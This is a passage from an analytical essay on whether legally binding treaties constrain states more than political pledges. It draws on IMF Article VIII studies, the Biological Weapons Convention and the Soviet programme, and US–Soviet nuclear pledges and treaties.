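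Von Stein estimated the inclination to restrict separately for signatories and non-signatories. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories, far too strong to put down to chance, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could have been chance. She then predicted the behaviour of an average non-signatory with each group's equation and treated the difference as the effect of the treaty. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing lowered by 13 percentage points the chance that they would return. From the second year on, the effect almost disappeared, although an ordinary model put it at 23 points.

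She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments. Qualifying to sign takes so much political effort that only governments that mean to keep payments open will bother. Investors can therefore use a signature to identify serious governments, but the signature gives them little protection if a government later changes its mind.

### The reply: a treaty can screen and constrain

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that evidence of screening does not count against constraint. Governments sign when they expect to comply, and a promise made at random would not be credible, but no government foresees everything. Suppose two governments both intend to keep payments open, but only one signs. Some years later, export prices collapse and both are tempted to ration foreign currency. If the signatory holds out longer because it has staked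 its reputation, the treaty has constrained it, even though it signed because of its good intentions. Simmons and Hopkins also argue that when countries liberalise early to prepare for the obligation, that is an effect of the treaty.

Simmons and Hopkins also had statistical objections. Von Stein's model of who signs included a variable that equals one only in years after a country has signed. This variable identifies signatories almost perfectly, and models of this type have no valid solution when that happens. The model gave 1,232 observations a predicted probability of signing above 0.999999. Simmons and Hopkins concluded that this flaw alone was reason to reject the estimates.

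They also found that selection explained little of the difference between the two studies, because von Stein had changed several other things at once. They showed this by rerunning her model with the correlations fixed at zero, which assumes there is no hidden selection.

| Years since last restriction | Effect of signing if hidden selection is ruled out | Effect of signing if it is allowed for |
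|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 points | 9.8 points |
| 1 | 16.4 points | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

Allowing for selection lowers the estimate by less than four points in every year shown. Most of the difference between Simmons's and von Stein's estimates came from how they handled time. Simmons fitted a smooth curve to the years since the last restriction, whereas von Stein used separate markers for the first two years. When Simmons and Hopkins added similar markers to Simmons's original model, its estimate for countries one year past their last restriction fell to about 12 points, almost the same as von Stein's.

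This defence creates a problem for Simmons, because in both columns the effect nearly disappears by the second year. Her finding that it lasts several years therefore also depends on how the model treats time. The estimates are also imprecise. In Simmons and Hopkins's replication, the 95 percent confidence interval around von Stein's 12.9-point estimate runs from −3.5 to 28.5.

### Comparing countries that look alike

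Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year windows and found 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year, and 1,634 without a signing that could serve as comparisons. Most of the comparison windows were unsuitable, because their estimated chance of signing averaged 2 percent, against 43 percent for the real signatories. The matched pairs had the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They were also similar on most of the economic measures, and on openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which Simmons and Hopkins used as signs of a government's will to liberalise.

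Between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories had a match, depending on how missing data were filled in. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year (95 percent confidence interval −0.7 to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the year after (3.9 to 43.1). The estimate for the year after is more informative, because the IMF generally did not let countries sign while they still had restrictions.

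Simmons and Hopkins accept that matching accounts only for measured differences between countries. A finance minister's views, for example, can change before any of the study's indicators do. The two authors suggest that researchers who know the countries examine the matched pairs for differences the data missed.

The matched countries are also a poor model of codification, in which a state promises to continue restraint it already practises. In the first matched dataset, the share of signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent over the four years before signing, so many probably lifted their restrictions at roughly the same time as they accepted the article. The 24-point estimate therefore includes the decision to liberalise as well as any effect of having promised to stay liberal.

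For such a country, the estimates by years since the last restriction are more relevant. They make it fairly likely that Article VIII helped governments keep restrictions off for the first year or so after lifting them. Any further conclusion depends on the choice of model.

None of these studies compares Article VIII with a pledge. Simmons argues that the article brings closer scrutiny than "a simple policy pronouncement", but her data do not record which uncommitted governments had made one. Even a perfect estimate of the article's effect would therefore be only an upper limit on the constraint it adds beyond a pledge, assuming that a pledge would not have reduced compliance.

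### Evidence from other treaties

It is also unclear how far Article VIII represents treaties in general. In the broadest review of the evidence, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) found 224 statistical studies of treaties between more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They concluded that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects.

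Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Article VIII, a finance rule that investors have reason to watch, may therefore be an unusually favourable case.

Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary from the team's research institute, attributes the findings of "no measurable effect" partly to treaties that failed and partly to a lack of rigorous studies. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A treaty with a large effect on a handful of states can therefore score lower than one with a tiny effect on thousands of trade relationships. Security treaties are likely to score low even when they work.

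Treaties with enforcement mechanisms were the other exception that Hoffman and colleagues reported. According to its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team had planned from the start to compare treaties by enforcement, rather than picking out the pattern afterwards. But governments decide which treaties get enforcement, and they may accept it most readily where they already intend to comply. The protocol also counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties, and campaigners can name and shame a government for breaking a voluntary pledge too.

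*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary that discusses the review, reports that Hoffman and colleagues think successful treaties work more through socialisation and changing norms than through long-term legal mechanisms. If they are right, the legal form may matter less than the meetings, reporting and public attention that come with it.

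Some studies of individual treaties deal with selection more directly. In a study published in 2013, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to take on treaty commitments in general, then compared members and non-members that were similarly willing. He found that the UN convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights, but he found no comparable improvement from the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights.

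Lupu and Matthew Fuhrmann applied the same idea to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2016. They found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for their general willingness to join treaties. This is the most direct statistical evidence that an arms control treaty restrains its members, although the adjustment may not capture a government's private views about nuclear weapons. Membership also brings inspections of civilian nuclear material, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the legal obligation from the effect of verification.

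Conduct in war is another test, because states are strongly tempted to break the rules and the enemy usually notices when they do. James Morrow's 2007 study of twentieth-century wars found that states largely responded in kind to the other side's conduct, and more so when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification was associated with better conduct among democracies but made little difference to other states. Simmons, by contrast, found that compliance depended on the rule of law rather than democracy, so it is hard to generalise about which governments a treaty constrains.

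### The same promise in two legal forms

Very little of this research compares binding and non-binding versions of the same promise. Environmental agreements offer the best opportunity to do so, because governments have made both kinds to clean up shared waters. In *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, Köppel and Sprinz (2019) tested whether binding agreements improve water quality more than non-binding ones, and expected that they would. They examined legal form on its own and then in combination with other features, including how precise the agreement was.

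Comparisons of binding and non-binding agreements need to account for precision, because binding agreements may have clearer wording. In *Do Regional Environmental Agreements*, a working paper on pollution in international waters between 1979 and 1990, Conte Grand found that more specific treaties had a greater effect on water quality. If rivers are cleaner under precise treaties than under vague pledges, the wording may explain some of the difference.

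Selection could also bias these comparisons in either direction. Governments may choose a binding form when they are confident of complying, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. If they keep their most ambitious promises non-binding, the non-binding agreements will have more failures.

The measurements may be unreliable too. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2014), in *Biases in International Environmental Datasets*, point out that most international environmental data depend on what governments choose to collect and publish. They looked for signs that political and economic interests had shaped European water monitoring from 1965 to 2005. A government that has signed a binding agreement has an added reason to put its monitoring stations where the water is clean.

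Studies of single soft-law instruments avoid some of these problems, but they usually have no treaty to use as a comparison. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined its effects in four high-income countries. Eleven months after the code was adopted, most informants reported that it had not directly caused any significant change in policy, and the findings four years later were much the same. A binding version might also have failed, because wealthy countries wanted the recruitment that the code was meant to limit.

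The WHO's tobacco treaty shows why a study has to separate an agreement from the policies it promotes. Researchers already had good evidence that many tobacco control measures reduce smoking, and a tobacco tax discourages smokers whether or not a treaty recommended it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* examines the separate question of whether adopting a treaty was an effective way to get such measures.

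Survey experiments can remove selection entirely because the researcher randomly chooses who hears about the treaty. In 2008 the political scientist Michael Tomz reported that people were less willing to support a policy when they were told it would violate international law. This suggests that voters care about legal obligations, but the experiment again compares a legal commitment with no commitment.

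To measure added constraint, an experiment would have to describe the same promise and the same breach to everyone in the same words, but tell half of them that the promise was legally binding and half that it was not. A clear difference between the two groups would support the idea that a treaty makes it politically harder to abandon restraint. However, the experiment would measure only opinions about a written scenario. In real life, a government can dispute that it broke the promise, and its supporters may believe it. The results also would not apply to breaches the public never hears about.

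### Why these methods do not carry over to arms control

The research on Article VIII benefited from conditions that are largely missing in arms control: the IMF publishes information on each country's restrictions, more than a hundred countries had to make the same decision, and economic trouble repeatedly tested their commitment.

The small number of cases seriously limits the evidence. Suppose that twenty states had given up a weapon, ten by treaty and ten by pledge, and that three of the states with a pledge later took it up again while none of the treaty members did. This would be weaker evidence for treaties than it looks, because even if legal form made no difference, there would be about a one in five chance that all three came from the same group. Real cases also differ in far more than legal form, and there are too few of them to find close matches.

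Secrecy can bias the results in favour of treaties. A state outside a weapons ban may develop the weapon openly, while a member has good reason to hide it. Researchers who count known weapons programmes will then miss more among members and overestimate the treaty's effect. They can't correct for this without some idea of how many programmes remain secret.

Matching also assumes that one country's decision to join does not affect how another behaves. This was already doubtful for Article VIII, since Simmons found that countries were much more likely to impose restrictions when others in their region did. In arms control the assumption is plainly false, because states respond to one another. If a treaty leads its members to disarm and a non-member shows restraint in response, comparing the two groups will miss part of the treaty's effect.

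The mechanism Simmons proposes for Article VIII does not transfer easily to weapons bans either. Thousands of investors can serve their own interests by withdrawing money from a country that breaks its word on payments. A state that breaks a weapons ban faces a few governments, which may have to accept serious losses or risks to punish it.

Finally, all these methods estimate averages, and the average effect of legal form will be close to zero if states are rarely tempted to take up the weapon again. A dataset may contain only one or two years in which a government was really tempted, or none, and researchers can't recognise those years without knowing what the government wanted at the time and why it held back.

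## What happened when the renunciation of biological weapons became a treaty without inspections?

We know more than usual about governments' intentions for biological weapons, because Washington has declassified its orders and senior Soviet scientists have defected. The United States gave up these weapons in 1969, before any treaty banned their production. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that followed but secretly expanded its own programme.

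### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, limit its biological research to defence and dispose of its stocks. His stated reason was that such weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). He asked for nothing in return. He said American intelligence would keep watching, so an enemy that did not show the same restraint would not take the United States by surprise.

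The renunciation also had less public motives. A government review lasting more than six months had found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, so on this account the renunciation was meant to give the false impression that they were not worth having. Nixon was also under attack for using herbicides in Vietnam. The announcement was also meant to help win Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, according to the U.S. Department of State.

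Most of these motives did not depend on a new treaty. A nuclear power that saw little use for germ weapons, and wanted others to think the same, had few reasons to go back to them.

The secret order behind the speech, the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), was less strict than the speech because it allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was needed to develop defences. In February 1970 the White House extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973.

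The one known lapse came to light in 1975, when a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that officers of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, contrary to the president's order. The order had called for an annual review of the biological programme, but nobody outside the agency seems to have noticed the toxin for five years.

### What the Convention added

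Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles in his November speech. The pledge was therefore never fully independent of the treaty, and the prospect of a treaty may have made the pledge easier to give. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* recounts the negotiations. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together until March 1971, when it accepted a separate biological ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The Senate held it up until December 1974 because of a dispute about herbicides and riot-control agents, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975. American restraint had depended on presidential orders for more than five years by then.

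| | American policy of 1969–70 | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Complete renunciation | No separate ban; the 1925 protocol continues to apply |
| Development and production | Research and development for defence only | Permanent ban, except for agents in types and quantities that have a peaceful or protective purpose |
| Existing stocks | Pentagon to recommend how to dispose of them | Destruction or conversion to peaceful use within nine months |
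| Help to other states | No rule | Ban on transfers and assistance |
| National measures | Orders to federal agencies | Duty to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on the state's territory |
| Suspected breach by another state | Watch by intelligence agencies | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Way out | A new presidential order | Three months' notice and a statement of reasons |

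The duty to destroy stocks required little of the United States, which had already destroyed its own. It did lead the head of every federal department and agency to certify, in January 1976, compliance as of 26 December 1975, nine months after the Convention took effect. This was a useful check on officials like those who had kept the toxin. But it came just after the Senate hearings, so the scandal may have been part of the reason for it.

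The treaty's duty to take national measures reached further than Nixon's order because it covered private persons as well as government agencies. Britain passed a law in 1974, but Congress did not make it a federal crime to develop or possess biological weapons until 1990, fifteen years after ratification. France declined to sign, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, and joined only in 1984. Yet it banned the weapons by statute in June 1972, eighteen years before the United States, one of the treaty's main sponsors. The negotiations probably prompted the French law, but France did not need to be a party to pass it.

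The Convention has no inspectors and no organisation to run it, and it does not require parties to declare laboratories or past programmes. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s its leaders approved a major expansion that would use new genetic engineering techniques. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation the government created about 1973 and presented as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. In 1975 Soviet diplomats declared that their country possessed no biological weapons.

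Ken Alibek was deputy director of Biopreparat until shortly before he emigrated in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s. He said a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make some 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production. Nobody has been able to check all his figures, and defectors have reasons to make their knowledge sound important. But Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed many other participants for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), also describe a very large programme that included work on plague, smallpox and anthrax.

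In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation under the Convention's consultation article and got the same answer. Well-informed outsiders could not be sure whether it was true. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to renounce the weapons, thought for some years that the meat story was plausible. He could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 he and his colleagues reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, which matched the wind direction on one day that April, and that animals had died further along the same line.

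The wider programme came to light after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied that the work was offensive, but the visitors left convinced that it was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, thirteen years after the accident at Sverdlovsk.

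### Did the treaty do nothing, or make things worse?

There is a strong case that the Convention did nothing to restrain the Soviet Union. The Soviet programme grew after signature, after entry into force and again after Sverdlovsk. The clearest example is Stepnogorsk, which the Soviet Union built in the early 1980s, when the United States was already accusing it of a breach. Suspicion seems to have affected where the work was done more than how much was done.

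Some critics go further and argue that the treaty gave the programme cover. The timing fits, since Soviet leaders approved the expansion at about the time they were agreeing to the ban. But the treaty could have provided cover only if it led others to lower their guard. It did not cause the United States to give up its biological weapons, because Nixon had already ordered that, and he had said openly that others might cheat. At most, the treaty made it easier for Soviet laboratories to pass as civilian and for foreign governments to put off an awkward argument.

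The Soviet Union would probably not have done less without the treaty. According to Alibek, his colleagues never believed that the Americans had stopped, and thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. In December 1991 Alibek visited the former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation, and he wrote that what he saw convinced him the American programme was over. If his account is right, the lack of inspections hid the Soviet breach from the Americans and also left Soviet officials free to believe in an American one. Inspections in the 1970s might not have changed Soviet policy, but they would have removed one of the arguments for it.

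The Convention did force the Soviet Union to hide its programme behind a civilian front and make false statements to other governments. Without that commitment, it could have run the same programme under ordinary military secrecy. Soviet papers that the journalist David Hoffman used in *The Dead Hand* (2009) show officials in the late 1980s planning how to prepare laboratories for possible foreign inspection. Concealment takes money and effort, so the treaty may have slowed the work slightly, though nobody has shown by how much.

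### Did it hold the United States to its decision?

The United States has never resumed its offensive programme, and no party has ever withdrawn from the Convention. From 1980 the United States believed that the Soviet Union, its main rival, was breaking the treaty, which would easily have met the withdrawal clause's requirement of "extraordinary events". The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union and greatly increased spending on biological defence, but it stayed in the treaty.

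In his November 1969 speech, Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, and the United States kept a stockpile for retaliation. It also stopped making new ones that year, though no treaty required it to, and started again in 1987 under Reagan. In the 1980s, then, the United States abandoned its unilateral restraint on chemical weapons, which no treaty barred it from making, but kept to its renunciation of biological weapons, which a treaty prohibited.

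The treaty does not explain all of this. American commanders wanted chemical weapons as a deterrent but had little interest in germ weapons, which act slowly and unpredictably. The United States had also halted production of chemical weapons without promising to give them up. No well-known declassified document shows that a president wanted to return to biological weapons but held back because of the Convention, so its power to restrain the United States may never have been seriously tested.

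Smaller decisions give better evidence. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how it worked. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether this was legal. They would have had less to argue about under Nixon's order, which expressly allowed, for defensive purposes, research into offensive aspects of biological agents. The Convention exempts agents held for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use contains no such exemption. The treaty was arguably stricter than the pledge here, and officials took the difference seriously, but the CIA still ran the tests. The treaty seems to have added a real but small constraint on the United States, mainly in borderline cases of what counts as defence.

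### What exposure cost Moscow, and what other states did

The Convention gave the United States grounds to demand an explanation in 1980. Ten years later, Pasechnik's evidence gave the United States and Britain firmer grounds to demand access. In 1992 they obtained a joint statement in which Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive work and agreed to visits. An American law of 1991 made aid for dismantling Soviet weapons conditional on certification that the recipient was committed to complying with its arms control agreements.

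Still, the Soviet Union faced only modest consequences. Neither government took it to the Security Council. After 1989 they kept their accusations mostly private, because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and nuclear weapons. The programme officially ended only when a new government took over that needed Western help and had no wish to defend its predecessor's secrets. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, before foreigners had seen Russia's military laboratories. Since 2021 the State Department has formally assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, a clear legal text strengthened the complaint but did not make anyone willing to sacrifice much to enforce it.

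The Soviet Union never made a pledge of its own, so we also cannot say how much less it would have suffered from being exposed if it had broken only a pledge. Canada, Sweden and Britain followed Nixon's announcement with statements that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any, while the Soviet Union kept negotiating. If the treaty affected Soviet policy, it did so by securing a promise that the Soviet government had not volunteered.

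The effect on other countries is harder still to judge. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, notes that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared and gives the Convention a major part of the credit. This is plausible, since governments accused of having such weapons deny it and none openly claims a right to them. But aversion to the weapons and the ban on using them are both older than the Convention, and military doubts about their value would also explain why few states pursued them.

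South Africa and Iraq were exceptions. South Africa became a party in 1975, and its apartheid government started a secret chemical and biological programme in the 1980s. Iraq had signed but not ratified the Convention when it produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons before the Gulf War of 1991. It ratified that year because the Security Council's ceasefire terms required it to. Inspectors then needed four years to get Iraq to admit that its programme had been offensive, even though they had far more intrusive powers than the Convention provides.

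More recently, Russia has used the complaint procedures against the United States. In September 2022 it called a consultative meeting over American support for laboratories in Ukraine. According to the State Department's account in Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs*, the two accused governments refuted the charges before delegations from 89 countries. Russia then took its complaint to the Security Council, where only China voted with it for an investigation. The charges were weak, but the Convention has no neutral body that could have examined and dismissed them.

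### The yearly declarations

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year on topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they extended the exchange to cover past offensive programmes and current defensive ones. These "confidence-building measures" rest on decisions of review conferences rather than the text of the treaty, and governments usually describe them as politically rather than legally binding.

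In most years since 1987, fewer than half of the parties filed a declaration, and the share reached about half only in the early 2020s. Many governments do not publish theirs. Nobody is required to check the contents, and the Soviet Union filed declarations from the start without mentioning its weapons programme.

The Montreal Protocol's patchy early reporting suggests that a legal duty to report would not have solved the problem by itself. Small states often lack the staff to fill in the forms. Such a duty would at least have made a false declaration a breach in itself, which is easier to prove than the existence of a hidden weapon.

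### The inspection protocol that failed

Iraq and the Soviet revelations persuaded many governments that the Convention needed inspections. Government experts studied possible methods in 1992 and 1993, and from 1995 a negotiating group worked on a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. The draft would have required parties to declare their defence programmes and certain other facilities, accept visits to declared sites and admit investigators after a serious accusation. A new international organisation would have run the system.

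In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said no amendment could fix it. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment and a small laboratory is easy to hide or clean. They also said visits would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. Supporters replied that inspectors could be useful without finding a weapon, because false declarations, refused visits and unexplained equipment would give other governments something to investigate, as the joint visits of 1991 had done.

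Both arguments have some force. The protocol would probably have missed a small programme, but one that employed tens of thousands of people would have been much harder to hide. The American refusal also bears on whether the treaty added constraint. The United States had accepted a permanent ban on weapons it did not want, and the Senate had approved it unanimously. When the other parties asked it to do something it would not have done anyway, which was to open its laboratories and companies to foreigners, it refused, as the sceptics of compliance would predict. The easy ratification of 1975 had therefore revealed little about American willingness to be inspected.

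### The talks in 2026

Verification did not return to the formal agenda until 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group decides by consensus. It failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and met again in February and August 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had at least informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft text. The group has five more days to negotiate, from 7 to 11 December, before it reports to the 2027 review conference.

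The percentage overstates the progress. On verification, the draft would set up another working group to discuss possible arrangements, and in August delegations were still arguing about whether those arrangements could be legally binding. The United States was among those that questioned the phrase "legally binding". Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, while most other states broadly support the draft. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes a deep dispute over transfers, in which some states want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep their right to refuse exports. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned that the whole process could collapse if the December session fails.

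The American position is hard to reconcile with President Donald Trump's promise to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 of an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification, but that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the other parties to spend less time on the proposal's details and to use the political opening.

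Software might help sift trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. It would still need data that governments are willing to share, and somebody would have to visit any suspicious sites it found. Guthrie's daily reports on the August 2026 session mention no American text on such a system.

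## How has nuclear restraint fared with and without a treaty in force?

Nuclear arms control offers closer comparisons because the same governments have, at different times, promised similar restraint in a ratified treaty, in a signed treaty that never took effect and in speeches. Satellites and seismometers have let outsiders see at least part of what those governments then did. But the cases differed in more than legal form. States may also have held back because others could check, because they could not quickly build more weapons, or because they had little use for what they were giving up.

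### Cuts by speech and cuts by treaty

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. He also ordered tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) off surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures on 5 October. Bush announced further measures on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin replied for Russia a day later. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

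Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes the American measures as "unilateral-reciprocal". Bush would act on his own but challenged Moscow to take comparable steps. Soviet leaders and close allies heard of the plan only hours before the speech. Koch notes that only the proposals for talks and for a formal agreement, which became the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START II), depended on a Soviet response, and the rest could begin at once. An earlier study of the same title (Koch, 2012) reports that bomber crews taxied their aircraft away from the alert parking areas the day after the speech. By that evening the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years.

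The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. NTI's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* reports that both countries completed their promised withdrawals and that the United States also finished destroying the warheads. Together they took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, which NTI calls the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date.

Russia had planned to finish destroying its warheads by 2000. In 1999 it reported the work as complete for some categories and "almost" complete for the rest, and in 2002 it moved the deadline to 2004, citing lack of money. Nobody outside Russia could check these claims. The two governments exchanged no stockpile figures, and their occasional updates gave only the share of weapons destroyed.

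Bush had strong reasons to act without waiting for a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* mentions the break-up of the Eastern bloc and his concern that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal. Short-range nuclear shells also had little military use in a reunited Germany. A treaty would have taken far too long to negotiate. The first START treaty had taken nine years, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist three months after Bush's speech.

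START II, the formal agreement that Bush proposed, was signed in January 1993 but never took effect. It would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The Russian parliament attached conditions that the US Senate never accepted, and in June 2002 Russia declared that it was no longer bound. The United States eventually reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each anyway, while Russia kept missiles with several.

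President George W. Bush also announced cuts without a treaty, but he later signed one. In November 2001, during Vladimir Putin's visit to Washington, he said the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads from about 6,000 to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. He saw no need for a treaty, and his officials regarded long negotiations as a relic of the Cold War. They also wanted to be free to raise the number again if the world became more dangerous.

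Putin wanted the promise in writing. Russia's missiles were wearing out faster than it could afford to replace them, so its arsenal would shrink in any case. The United States, however, could store the warheads it removed and put them back later. A treaty would also outlast Bush's presidency and treat Russia as an equal. This mattered more after Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Senior US senators wanted a treaty too, since it would need their consent. Bush gave way, and the two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), or Moscow Treaty, in May 2002.

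| | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Moscow Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Parallel announcements, 1991–92 | Treaty, in force from June 2003 |
| Main subject | Tactical weapons | Deployed strategic warheads |
| Limit | No overall number | 1,700–2,200 on each side by 31 December 2012 |
| Duty to destroy warheads | Promised for most land-based tactical weapons | None |
| Verification | None | None of its own; START inspections continued until December 2009 |
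| Way out | A new announcement | Three months' notice, with no need to claim extraordinary events |

The Moscow Treaty's limit was to take effect on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. By early 2009 the United States had gone below that limit of 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and it reported 1,968 at the end of the year. New START replaced the treaty in 2011.

SORT comes unusually close to a direct measurement of what codification adds, because it required the same warhead cuts that Bush had announced six months before he signed it. The United States completed those cuts more than three years early, so the treaty added almost no constraint on it during that decade. The treaty might have restrained a later president who wanted to restore the warheads, but Barack Obama wanted further cuts.

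The interests of Washington and Moscow explain most of what both the 1991 pledges and the 2002 treaty achieved. The pledges produced faster and probably deeper cuts than the treaty because both governments were afraid of losing control of small, portable weapons. But the pledges lacked verification, and that has had lasting consequences. In 2018 the Trump administration accused Russia of violating them. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior American official for arms control, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

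A treaty modelled on SORT would not have settled that dispute, because it would have had no inspectors either. Settling it would have required opening warhead stores to inspectors, and no agreement has ever regulated or verified nuclear stockpiles (Sokov, 2026, *End of New START*).

The 1991 pledges are also easy to drop. Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon that President George H. W. Bush removed from the fleet. If the navy deploys it, the United States will have dropped part of its earlier restraint without having to notify anyone.

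### The test moratorium that collapsed

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries agreed to suspend tests once negotiations on a ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, all three stopped.

No country signed the testing moratorium, and its terms soon loosened. In December 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States would consider itself free to resume testing from the new year but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, held its first test in February 1960. The countries had also not agreed on what counted as a test. American scientists secretly carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields during the moratorium,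 and Eisenhower did not regard them as weapons tests.

On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It set off the first bomb two days later and dozens more that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. It must have prepared for months while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a major series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

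The moratorium had lasted 34 months when Khrushchev announced that Soviet testing would resume. A binding treaty might have made him hesitate, but he wanted to test new weapons and intimidate the West. Keeping his plans secret helped him do this, but he had no need to hide the tests themselves, so better detection would not have stopped him.

### What the 1963 ban added

The Geneva talks had stalled over underground tests, which seismometers of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which offered no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided this dispute by not covering underground tests. Each side could detect most other tests from outside the other's territory, for example by sampling the air for radioactive debris.

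No party is known to have broken the ban with a test in the atmosphere, in space or under water. The one suspicious case is a double flash that an American satellite recorded over the South Atlantic in September 1979. Many analysts think it was a test by Israel, which is a party to the treaty, but nobody has publicly proved this. Some American and Soviet underground explosions also leaked radioactive material across borders, contrary to the treaty. The two governments complained to each other but did not let the leaks endanger the treaty.

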